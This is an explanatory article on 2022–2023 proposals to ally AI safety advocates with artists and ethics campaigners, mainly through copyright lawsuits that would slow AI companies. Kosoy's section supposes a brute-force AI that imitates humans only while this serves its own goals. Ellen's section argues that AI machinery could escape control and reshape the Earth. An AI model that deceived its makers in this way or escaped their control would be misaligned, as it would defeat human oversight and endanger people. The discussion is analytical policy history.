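# Proposals to ally AI safety advocates with artists and AI-ethics campaigners against AI companies

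## Background: three groups with different complaints about AI companies

From late 2022, some people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe proposed an alliance with two groups that had their own complaints about AI companies: artists and writers whose works the companies had copied, and campaigners against bias, surveillance and exploited labour. The three groups would work together to restrict the companies, mainly by funding copyright and data lawsuits. The best-known advocate was Remmelt Ellen, a coordinator of AI Safety Camp (an online programme in which volunteer teams work on AI safety), who proposed a funding plan in 2023. Others in the same community disliked the idea from the start. In December 2022, Matthew Barnett argued against siding with artists.

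### What each group feared and wanted

Safety advocates worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Many of them write on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Their greatest fear is that AI will kill everyone, which is known as extinction risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in this camp, published an open letter. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs will not.

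This camp was well funded. The institute received about €3.5 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The field's largest regular funder was Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The camp also had unusual access to the companies it criticized. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

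AI-ethics campaigners are researchers and activists mainly concerned with harm that AI systems and companies already cause. Their best-known text is the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models. Google pushed out two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in the dispute over it. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million in foundation grants. The campaigners wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, as DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued. They had less money than the safety advocates but a strong position in universities and the press.

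Creatives are the artists, writers, voice actors, musicians and others whose works companies use to train AI models. In 2023, the concept artist Karla Ortiz told a US Senate subcommittee that companies had used almost all of her work, including designs for Marvel films, to train image generators "without consent, credit, or compensation" (*Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*). She had already worked on three productions that used generative AI, and some of her peers had lost jobs. She wanted companies to train only on work whose creators had opted in, and to disclose what they trained on. She also said she was not fundamentally opposed to the technology.

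A company that licensed everything it used could therefore satisfy many creatives while still building more capable AI with more data, computing power and money, but this would not satisfy safety advocates who wanted that development to stop. Creatives and AI-ethics campaigners were closer to each other. When Ortiz looked into image generators in 2022, she consulted the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and researchers at DAIR, and she names no one from the safety camp among her advisers.

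### How models learn from scraped works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (May 2025) gives the example of "Twinkle twinkle", after which a trained model will most likely produce "little star". The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. Developers feed in text, measure how badly the model predicts it, and change the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web by automated programs, a practice called scraping.

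Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, learn from captioned pictures. During training, software adds noise to a picture in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to undo the steps. It also learns which captions go with which visual patterns. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's text prompt.

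The training images for Stable Diffusion came from LAION, a German non-profit that Stability AI helped to fund. LAION's dataset pairs 5.8 billion images with text. Campaigners call this "data laundering", meaning that a company trains a commercial model on works or personal data taken without consent, often through a dataset gathered for research. Ortiz credits the phrase to the technologist Andy Baio.

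### Copyright, fair use and remedies

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it. It covers a particular painting or text, but not ideas or styles. This was a problem for the artists, because much of their anger was about style. The name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, had become a more popular prompt than Picasso's, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), and Ortiz said it had been used in prompts about 400,000 times by December 2022. A new picture in Rutkowski's style does not necessarily infringe copyright. Artists can more easily challenge the copies that a company makes to train its model.

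In the United States the usual defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, with no set formula: the purpose of the use (including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose), the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The Copyright Office's 2025 analysis partly supported both sides. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025) reports its conclusion that companies presumptively infringe when they copy works for training data, which leaves the company to justify the copying. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the office's view that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative".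 When Ortiz testified in July 2023, the courts had not yet decided how fair use applies to generative AI.

The European Union's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market permits text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works, under two exceptions to copyright. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works they have lawful access to for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works they have lawful access to unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Artists who don't want companies to mine their work therefore have to object. Ortiz thought this was the wrong way round, partly because removing a work's influence from a large trained model is close to impossible without destroying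 the model and starting again, so opting out after training achieves little.

A claimant who wins can ask for damages (money) or an injunction (a court order to stop doing something). US law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. A permanent injunction is harder to get. The claimant must show an irreparable injury that money cannot repair, and persuade the judge that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. The difference matters to anyone hoping to slow AI through the courts, because a rich company can pay damages and keep training, unless the sum is ruinous, whereas an injunction could take a model off the market.

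### The artists organise

ArtStation is a portfolio site for artists who work in games and film. In early December 2022, AI-generated images began to appear on its front page. The illustrator Nicholas Kole saw a protest picture there, a red prohibition sign over the letters "AI", reposted it to keep it visible, and invited others on Twitter to do the same, as Kole recounts in Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022). By 14 December, thousands of users had posted the picture and it dominated the trending page. Some wanted the site to ban AI images, and others wanted it to at least label them. ArtStation replied that it did not want to "become a gatekeeper" whose terms would stifle AI research.

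Two days later the site added a "NoAI" tag that artists could attach to works they wanted kept out of training. The protest continued because artists had to tag each work separately and untagged works counted as available for training, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). By 23 December ArtStation had begun hiding or removing the protest posts under its terms of service, according to Carter's *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* (2022).

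The same month, the Concept Art Association, an advocacy body for entertainment artists with Ortiz on its board, asked the public for $270,000 to lobby in Washington. The largest budget item was $187,500 to employ a full-time lobbyist for a year. The appeal, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, raised $285,560 from about 5,000 donors. It called for new copyright and privacy laws, payment for artists whose work had been used in a model, removal of their work from existing datasets and models, and a strict code of ethics of the kind AI-ethics organisations advocated.

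That money bought the association considerable access. Within nine months its people had met the head of the Copyright Office and the staff of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, whose framework for AI policy then included a line on creators' copyright concerns. The same effort led to Ortiz's invitation to testify. But access is still short of legislation, and the money did not last. The Concept Art Association's second appeal, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies- Year 2*, shows $41,930 raised of $271,900 sought.

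On 13 January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in San Francisco. DeviantArt, a site for artists, had released a paid image generator built on Stable Diffusion. The complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, available as an exhibit in Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), alleges copyright infringement, removal of the information that identifies a work's author, misuse of the artists' names and unfair competition. The plaintiffs asked for damages and a permanent injunction. One of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick (2023), calculated in *We’ve filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* that nominal damages of $1 per image would come to about $5 billion.

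The plaintiffs' account of the technology was weaker than their account of the copying. They called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool" that stores compressed copies of its training images. But the released model was a file of about four gigabytes, or at most a byte or two per image, which is far too small to hold copies of them all. Models do still reproduce some images closely. Ortiz cites researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University who estimated that this happens in 1.88% of outputs, after checking against only a small part of the training data. According to Williams in *AI and Artists' IP*, the judge found the complaint "defective in many respects" in October 2023, but let the central claim of direct infringement proceed.

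### Safety advocates begin to discuss slowing AI

On 22 December 2022, while ArtStation's users were still protesting, the AI safety researcher Katja Grace complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about extinction had hardly considered trying to slow AI down. She wrote that they had been willing to try to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence but dismissed coordination among humans as too ambitious. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power, for safety or ethical reasons.

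Her main target was the belief that slowing down means losing an arms race. Grace described a game in which two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. In a second version, any building destroys everything. In a third, it does so with a probability of 50%. The payoffs to one player are:

| Game | Both build | Only you build | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
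|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain destruction | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of destruction | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other player does, but it is always worse if destruction is certain. If the probability of destruction is 50%, the best move is to copy the other player, so two players who trust each other not to build have no reason to race. With these payoffs, copying is best for any probability between 45% and 90%, but someone who puts the danger at 10% is still in an arms race. Grace stressed that the numbers were invented. She wanted to show that nobody could simply assume a race.

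Two of Grace's other arguments are more relevant to an alliance with artists. Critics expected regulators who did not understand advanced AI to write useless rules. Grace answered that ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, and that obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than steering it. Critics also feared that pushing for slower progress would betray friends in the AI companies. She replied that those researchers had no right to endanger the world, and that plenty of people outside the safety community had a stake and could act themselves. She did not mention copyright or the artists' protest, and the essay used pictures from Midjourney, which the artists sued three weeks later.

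### The quarrel between the ethics and safety camps

AI-ethics campaigners were on bad terms with AI safety advocates, though the two groups seemed natural partners in restraining AI companies, and the pause letter of March 2023 made relations worse. The letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in support. Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, responded in a joint statement on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They said talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were doing to people now and made the products sound more impressive than they were.

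The letter's critics also objected to the philosophy behind it. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called the Future of Life Institute "longtermist", a word for people who give great moral weight to the far future, and linked it to a vision of space colonies and "trillions of digital people". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have.

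Safety advocates had the opposite priorities. They reasoned that even a modest chance of AI killing everyone outweighs the harm of biased software, and Grace cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put that chance at 5–10%. Some also denied that the two causes compete. The EA Forum post *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* uses the EU's AI Act to argue that both benefit from shared attention. In the worst exchanges, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), one side attributed malign intent to the founders of AI safety, and the other dismissed ethics research as non-technical or too small to matter for humanity's future.

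Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipated risks from capable systems, but researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. This overlap is only weak evidence that they would campaign together. The comparison also left out blog posts, and much of the quarrel between the two fields took place on blogs and social media.

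On 16 March 2023, two weeks before the *Stochastic Parrots* team's statement, Gideon Futerman tried to reconcile the two camps. In *We are fighting a shared battle* (2023), he argued that they had the same opponent. In his view, whether AI is a stupid parrot or on the verge of superintelligence, the harm comes from a few companies with the power to take risks on everyone's behalf, and the remedy is to curb that power. Futerman, who worked on solar geoengineering, said that much smaller coalitions had stopped that technology's development for at least a decade. He wanted a broad movement that would use the press, protest and the law, and he listed "supporting copyright suits" among its possible tools.

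A commenter worried that working with allies who had different worldviews would make honest reasoning harder, because people would avoid saying things those allies found weird. Another weakness of Futerman's case is that it persuades mainly those who already want the companies to stop. Many safety advocates at the time hoped that the more careful companies would reach advanced AI first, and some worked at those companies.

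## The December 2022 dispute over siding with artists

Four days after Grace's essay on slowing AI down, Barnett (2022) urged LessWrong readers not to take up the artists' cause. In his post of 26 December 2022, *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, he used "neo-luddites" to mean people who oppose AI to protect livelihoods, a name taken from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Some of his friends did not share the artists' complaint but thought siding with them would slow AI down. Barnett sympathised with artists who would lose income, but he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment was far too valuable to give up for their sake.

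He objected to people campaigning for the artists' own policies on the reasoning that any slowdown is "better than nothing", which he thought was possibly a little dishonest and likely to backfire. He did not object to people simply saying that they also wanted to delay AI, for a different reason.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett wrote that if AI progress depended on a single input, slowing it by any means might well be good, because people would have more time to think and experiment. But it has several, mainly computing power, data and algorithms, and a law that blocks one leaves the others free to grow.

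One danger is an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or know-how that allows a sudden jump in capability once a restriction ends. If a law froze training data for ten years while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could combine new data with ten years of other improvements as soon as the law lapsed, and safety researchers would have little time to study the result. Barnett said that others had raised this objection and that it was not his main one.

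His main objection was that restricting data would lead people to build different AI systems than restricting computing power would, and some systems are easier to align, meaning to give the goals their makers intend. He wanted rules that favour the safer kinds. Artists want to protect their work and income, so the rules they seek would favour safer systems only by coincidence. Poor rules, once passed, could also be very hard to replace with better ones.

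Barnett's example was a copyright reform that would let companies train commercial models only on very permissively licensed text, such as public-domain works. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to "a person from over 95 years ago", since US copyright in old books lasts 95 years. Developers might also be unable to get particular data they needed for alignment, though he admitted that nobody yet knew which data that would be.

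Barnett conceded that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, there might be little else to do except join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed rules. He called this "desperate, but sensible". But he was somewhat more optimistic about how much time was left, and expected later chances to regulate AI explicitly to prevent extinction.

Barnett's five years end in December 2027. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and solving famous open problems in mathematics. He did not define "very powerful", and none of this amounts to an AI that has escaped human control, but his exception now looks much closer to applying than he expected. He was right about the later chances. The pause letter came out three months after his post, and the one-sentence statement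 on extinction two months after that, so safety advocates could make their own case in public without relying on the artists' case.

### The replies

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, supported Barnett and made the worry about data more specific. He argued that language models learn human values mainly by imitating what people have written, so broad limits on human data would make the imitation less robust and lose some of the subtler parts of those values. He also thought such limits might be unfair, because the people whose writing was left out would have no influence on the values of the first transformative systems.

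Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch, doubted that copyright would hinder alignment work. He expected the helpful data to be ratings, direct feedback on a model's answers and the like, which are mostly not public anyway. Lauro Langosco made a similar point about conversations with ChatGPT users, which artists were not trying to restrict. Langosco thought any strong restriction would obviously slow capabilities, while its effects on alignment were more speculative and probably smaller.

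Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, thought Barnett was asking the wrong question, because a rule that hinders alignment research can still be worth having if it hinders risky research more. He asked for a concrete story in which data limits would hurt alignment researchers more than capabilities researchers, but no one in the thread really gave one. Pope's comment comes closest, though it explains how alignment would suffer without making the comparison. Casper also saw advantages in the artists' rules that Barnett had ignored. Restrictive copyright law would reduce the revenue of companies that were speeding up AI, and a precedent set for image generators could later apply to more dangerous systems. For anyone who supports such a law, the lock-in that worried Barnett is an advantage, because the law would be hard to repeal.

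Casper also complained that Barnett had attacked a position nobody held. In Casper's view, safety advocates could ally with artists for particular purposes without adopting their whole programme. Langosco agreed, and expected a successful alliance to look for common interests and push only for those. A commenter called c.trout thought Barnett had also exaggerated what the artists wanted. According to c.trout, they wanted companies to ask permission or pay, as companies already tended to do with music, and c.trout had heard of no one who wanted to ban the scraping of ordinary, non-artistic text. Another commenter, Dzoldzaya, rejected the idea that safety advocates could choose the rules, and thought that at best they would have a say alongside others who each wanted something slightly different.

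David Manheim, who works on AI policy, found the advice too abstract to guide any decision. He thought "don't ally with X on topic Y" mostly encourages people to condemn their colleagues, because it gives no criteria for when working together is good or bad. Barnett conceded that he had been vague, but said specifically that he would not endorse donating to the Concept Art Association's lobbying fund. Manheim agreed that the donation would be ineffective. Barnett also restored the word "Slightly" to the title.

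Sevilla did the most to make the question concrete. He listed what the artists were likely to ask for and judged each item separately:

| Likely demand | Sevilla's view |
|---|---|
| No copyright protection for AI-generated images | Agnostic. It makes AI images less profitable, but sets an odd double standard. |
| Training data strictly opt-in | Agnostic. It makes training more troublesome, but could create a market for datasets. |
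| Compulsory labels on AI content | Slightly good for safety. |
| Pressure on social media sites to show AI content less | Agnostic. It makes AI images less profitable. |

The artists' most important demand was that training data be opt-in. Sevilla replied that hardly anyone sold training data in 2022 because copyright in it was so difficult to enforce. If the law made such data easier to own, companies would have more reason to build large, carefully chosen datasets, so a rule meant to slow developers could end up helping them.

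Chris Leong feared that copyright restrictions would slow responsible projects in Western countries and leave less responsible ones elsewhere unaffected. A commenter called Noosphere89 quoted a related argument about limits on computing power by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah argued that such limits might bind the companies that say they are building human-level AI and employ safety teams, but miss those that say they are only making powerful tools. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) repeats the concern about foreign rivals alongside a survey in which 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners supported the artists' central demand, opposing training on copyrighted material without explicit consent.

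### Kosoy's three thresholds

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, gave the most careful reply to Barnett. She thought most restrictions on data and computing power might well be good, depending on how strict they were. She compared the resources that three kinds of transformative AI would need.

The first is unaligned AI built by people who know all the key algorithms and make no attempt to align it. The second is aligned AI, which needs more, for reasons such as the overhead of safeguards or the need to avoid efficient methods that its designers do not fully understand. The third is AI that developers might get by scaling up something like today's algorithms. Kosoy believes that these algorithms lack some key ingredients of general intelligence, but that a large enough training run might produce them by accident, much as evolution produced intelligent humans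 without being intelligent itself. Such an AI would probably be unaligned whatever its makers had trained it to do. It might imitate humans only for as long as this served its own goals. If she is right, Pope's hope of passing on values through imitation fails for this kind of AI.

Kosoy gave no figures. As an illustration, with numbers invented here, suppose that unaligned AI by well-understood methods needs 10 units of resources, aligned AI 30, and unaligned AI by brute-force training 100. A legal cap on resources would then have these effects:

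| Cap | Unaligned AI, well-understood methods (10) | Aligned AI (30) | Unaligned AI, brute force (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20 units | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 50 units | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| 150 units | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A cap of 5 delays transformative AI, because nobody can build any of the three. A cap of 20 is the worst choice for anyone who hopes for aligned AI, since the only transformative AI that people can build is unaligned. A cap of 50 is in the range Kosoy recommends. It rules out brute force, the path that needs the least understanding, but still allows aligned AI. It does not stop a careless developer who knows the right algorithms, so it works only if aligned systems can hold their own against unaligned ones, which she thought plausible. With a cap of 150, a company could reach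 transformative AI by spending enough on methods it does not understand.

Now suppose that a government starts with the cap of 5 and raises it by 5 units a year. Unaligned AI becomes possible after one year, when the cap reaches 10. Aligned AI becomes possible only four years later, when the cap reaches 30, and until then only unaligned AI can be built legally. Kosoy therefore warned against a very strict limit that is relaxed gradually. But raising the cap from 5 to 50 in a single day would cause the sudden jump described in the overhang objection, so a very strict limit is hard to end safely either way. A rule requiring companies to license their data would probably loosen gradually, as they bought more data each year.

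The model also depends on the order of the thresholds. Kosoy guessed that brute force needs more resources than aligned AI does, but she wasn't sure. If aligned AI needed 120 units in the example, no cap could allow it and still exclude brute force. She also pointed out that there is more than one kind of resource, so a limit on data and a limit on computing power could have quite different effects.

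### Does restricting data restrict capability?

Barnett and most of his critics assumed that a law on training data would significantly affect what AI can do. Barnett worried that this would hurt alignment, while Casper and Langosco welcomed it as a way to slow AI development. Nobody in the thread had experiments to cite, but researchers have since trained many models on restricted text. They measure a model's size in parameters (its weights) and the amount of text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

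The mildest restriction, letting owners opt out, hardly slows AI developers down. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. For one model in each pair, they removed every site that disallowed AI companies' scrapers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens but did not reduce general ability. The restricted model averaged 42.8% on ten standard tests, compared with 42.5% for the unrestricted one. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%, partly because other sites republish the news. They did find a loss in medical knowledge, where a few large publishers matter more. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of opt-out to a model with 70 billion parameters and still had 15 trillion tokens to train it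 on.

Artists wanted opt-in, which is much stricter than opt-out. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and wikis. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on school and university subjects and on programming, but weaker on everyday common sense, probably because few people put an open licence on personal blogs or hobby pages. In a smaller comparison, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, a model trained on a good web dataset still did better on most tests.

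The Common Pile's main limit is its size. To train the second model on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model with about as many parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. Models trained only on the Common Pile have stayed small; the one in *Anchored Decoding* (2026) has 1.8 billion parameters.

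Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, built something like the person from 95 years ago whom Barnett imagined. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and compared it with a "modern twin" of identical design, trained with the same amount of computation on today's web. The pre-1931 model was nearly as good at basic language and arithmetic and clearly worse on knowledge, though about half of that gap disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Given examples of Python code, it could write only trivial programs. Part of its weakness comes from bad scans, which make old text much less useful for training.

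In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back further and tested several models on the same questions. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 36.1% |
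| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Web, to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern, to 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | 65.9% |

So a law that allowed training only on works whose copyright has expired would set developers back by years. It would also affect models' values, as Pope feared. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture of its sources and can produce offensive output. But Barnett's scenario would require a much stricter law than the artists were asking for. Under an opt-in rule, companies could still use everything in the Common Pile, most of which is modern, and could pay for more.

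Companies can also train models on text written by existing models. For *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Li, Bubeck and colleagues trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, almost entirely on artificial textbooks. It scored 40.2% on a test of school mathematics, against 14.6% for Llama 2, a model five times larger. The two scored about the same on ARC-Challenge (44.4% against 43.4%), but phi-1.5 did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (37.6% against 45.3%). Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) also reports that models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests of knowledge and made more things up.

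Phi-1.5 is also evidence against Pope, because it suggests that training on less human text can give a model fewer bad examples to imitate. Li and colleagues asked several models to continue a sentence about the first thing a newly self-aware AI would do. Falcon-7B, which was trained on web text, produced a continuation about killing humans, while phi-1.5 produced one about trying to understand them. A single prompt is weak evidence, but phi-1.5 also failed fewer of the 86 prompts designed to draw out toxic answers (34, compared with 50 for Falcon and 54 for Llama 2).

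Newer work combines open sources with synthetic text. In *MixtureVitae* (2025), Nguyen, May and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mostly permissively licensed text plus synthetic exercises. It solved 53% of the school mathematics problems, against 6% for the same model trained on Common Pile data and 2–3% on ordinary web datasets. Models trained on the best web datasets still scored higher on average across ten general tests. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers led by the French company Pleias expanded about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. Their 600-million-parameter model came within 4.7 points of Qwen's model of the same size on multiple-choice tests after training on less than a hundredth as much text, but it has little knowledge beyond its source articles. Artificial data that is not language seems a poorer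 substitute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating a small stock of real text worked better than any curriculum of such data.

These results weaken both sides of the 2022 argument. If companies can replace much of what a copyright law takes away, the law does less harm to alignment than Barnett feared, gives foreign rivals less of an advantage than Leong feared, and slows AI less than Casper and Langosco hoped. But the tests cover small models, and nobody has tried to build one of the strongest systems from licensed text alone. Most of the synthetic text also came from models trained on scraped works. Willison (2026) pointed out that even talkie's chat version relied on Claude for part of its training. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile because it is legally unclear whether it can carry an open licence. A law that restricted scraping but not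 the output of existing models would therefore favour the companies that had already scraped the most.

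## Remmelt Ellen's 2023 plan to fund lawsuits, and the objections to it

In summer 2023, Ellen produced a plan for helping the artists. Participants in the December 2022 thread had suggested only a possible donation to the artists' lobbying fund. Ellen had co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands and helped launch the first AI Safety Camp, and ran the programme with Linda Linsefors. The plan depended on money from the effective altruism movement, which Ellen was coming to distrust and later left over what a forum profile calls its "overreaches".

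When a friend forwarded Barnett's post, Ellen replied bluntly that Barnett had assumed advanced AI was inevitable. If nobody can make such AI safe, Ellen wrote, it is pointless to argue over which data might help with alignment.

Ellen made the case for lawsuits in three texts. *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling* (mid-2023) was a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors discuss and fund projects in public. *4 types of AGI selection, and how to constrain them* (August 2023) gave the theory behind the request. *We are not alone* (September 2023), posted on the EA Forum, presented a plan to help creatives and drew the most detailed objections from readers.

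### The argument

Ellen's argument began with research on how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to Ellen, people who had studied the problem for ten years or more had made little progress, and most of them thought a full solution would take many decades at the current pace. Over the same ten years, companies had scaled up their models until the models could replace some human workers. In Ellen's view, slowing the companies would give researchers time to catch up, or to find out that control is impossible.

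Ellen believes it is impossible, for reasons worked out with a research mentor, Forrest Landry. They argue that a complex AI affects its surroundings in countless small ways, and that any system for monitoring those effects needs many more parts, which have side effects of their own. Some small effects grow into large ones, and parts whose effects help the machinery survive and multiply will spread, whatever goals its designers gave it. On this view, the machinery eventually reshapes the Earth to suit itself and humans die out.

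One reader replied that a well-designed first AI could build a successor with error correction good enough to keep it uncorrupted almost indefinitely. Ellen answered that correcting errors at one level, such as flipped bits in memory, does little about errors at higher levels, which are harder even to define. Another critic asked why India still has sacred cows if whatever is adaptive wins in the end. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's co-organiser wrote that they disagreed about AI risk, so they had split the camp into two streams. The co-organiser was still trying to understand why Ellen thought alignment was impossible.

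The Manifund proposal says donors need not decide whether controlling AI is very hard or impossible, because the plan works the same way in either case. This is mostly right, since anyone who thinks researchers need more time has a reason to slow the companies, and Ellen's claims about law, data and money do not depend on whether control is possible. But the answer affects how serious the plan's drawbacks are. A copyright ruling could deprive alignment researchers of useful data, and safety staff inside the companies could turn hostile. Someone who thinks control is difficult but possible has to count both as drawbacks, whereas if control is impossible, the lost data does not matter and the hostility matters little.

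*4 types of AGI selection* describes how Ellen expected dangerous AI to arise. Training improves a model's code, engineers keep whatever works, companies reinvest their profits in more machinery, and components that help to sustain themselves persist. Ellen therefore preferred to define AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery". The process needs four inputs, and some group was already fighting the companies over each of them:

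| Input | What companies do, according to Ellen | Who already resists | What Ellen would eventually ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Take works and personal data without consent | Creatives, privacy regulators, data workers, people who audit datasets | Taking in data above a set rate |
| Workers | Mislead researchers, underpay data workers, replace employees | Unions, researchers who quit or leak documents | Models that act in the same domain they learn from |
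| Uses | Sell "general-purpose" models for work that needs specialised safety testing | AI-ethics researchers, safety engineers, journalists | Models that cover several domains, or whose output exceeds a set limit |
| Computing power | Pollute through mining, chip factories and data centres | Climate researchers, residents near data centres | Processing above a set rate |

*What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a later forum post, states similar bans more plainly. For example, no machine could take people's data without their consent or learn more than one job. Such rules would outlaw every general chatbot, so the plan's final aim went far beyond anything creatives were asking the courts for.

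Ellen put lawsuits over data first because victims can trace that harm most easily. If an engineer leaks the contents of a training set, authors can see which of their books the company copied. Someone who falls ill from pollution can rarely trace the illness to a particular chip factory. Ellen also thought that people fight harder against a harm aimed at them personally. By mid-2023, Ellen had counted more than 25 organisations acting for people whose data AI companies had taken. Suits over negligent uses of AI would come next, although liability is harder to prove in those cases. Suits over pollution would take years.

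This ranking measures how easily someone can bring a suit, not how much a victory would slow AI. The experiments with licensed and synthetic text suggest that companies can replace much of the data they might lose. A commenter on *We are not alone* raised the same possibility by linking to the newly released phi-1.5 paper. Ellen, who claimed no expertise in machine learning, accepted that licensed textbooks might be enough for a pretty good chatbot but doubted that such a model could respond to as many situations as ChatGPT.

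The next step was to seek injunctions under existing laws, which would need no treaty or new legislation. Ellen also thought companies had less influence over judges than over regulators, and gave two examples: OpenAI had lobbied to keep GPT out of a "high risk" category, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the company itself judge whether its models are too dangerous. A commenter replied that governments placed almost no limits on scaling, so regulation could hardly make things worse. Ellen answered that weak rules could replace stronger ones that governments would otherwise pass. Barnett had made much the same argument against copyright restrictions.

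Ellen thought the EU was the best place to sue. By September 2023 creatives had filed six class actions in the United States and none in Europe. *We are not alone* states that commercial text and data mining is illegal in the EU, because the 2019 directive keeps an older condition that exceptions to copyright must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. This overstates the law, because Article 4 of the directive allows such mining unless the rights holder opts out, and a court would have to decide how far the older condition narrows that exception. Ellen also argued that German law no longer treated LAION's dataset as research only, because of Stability AI's support.

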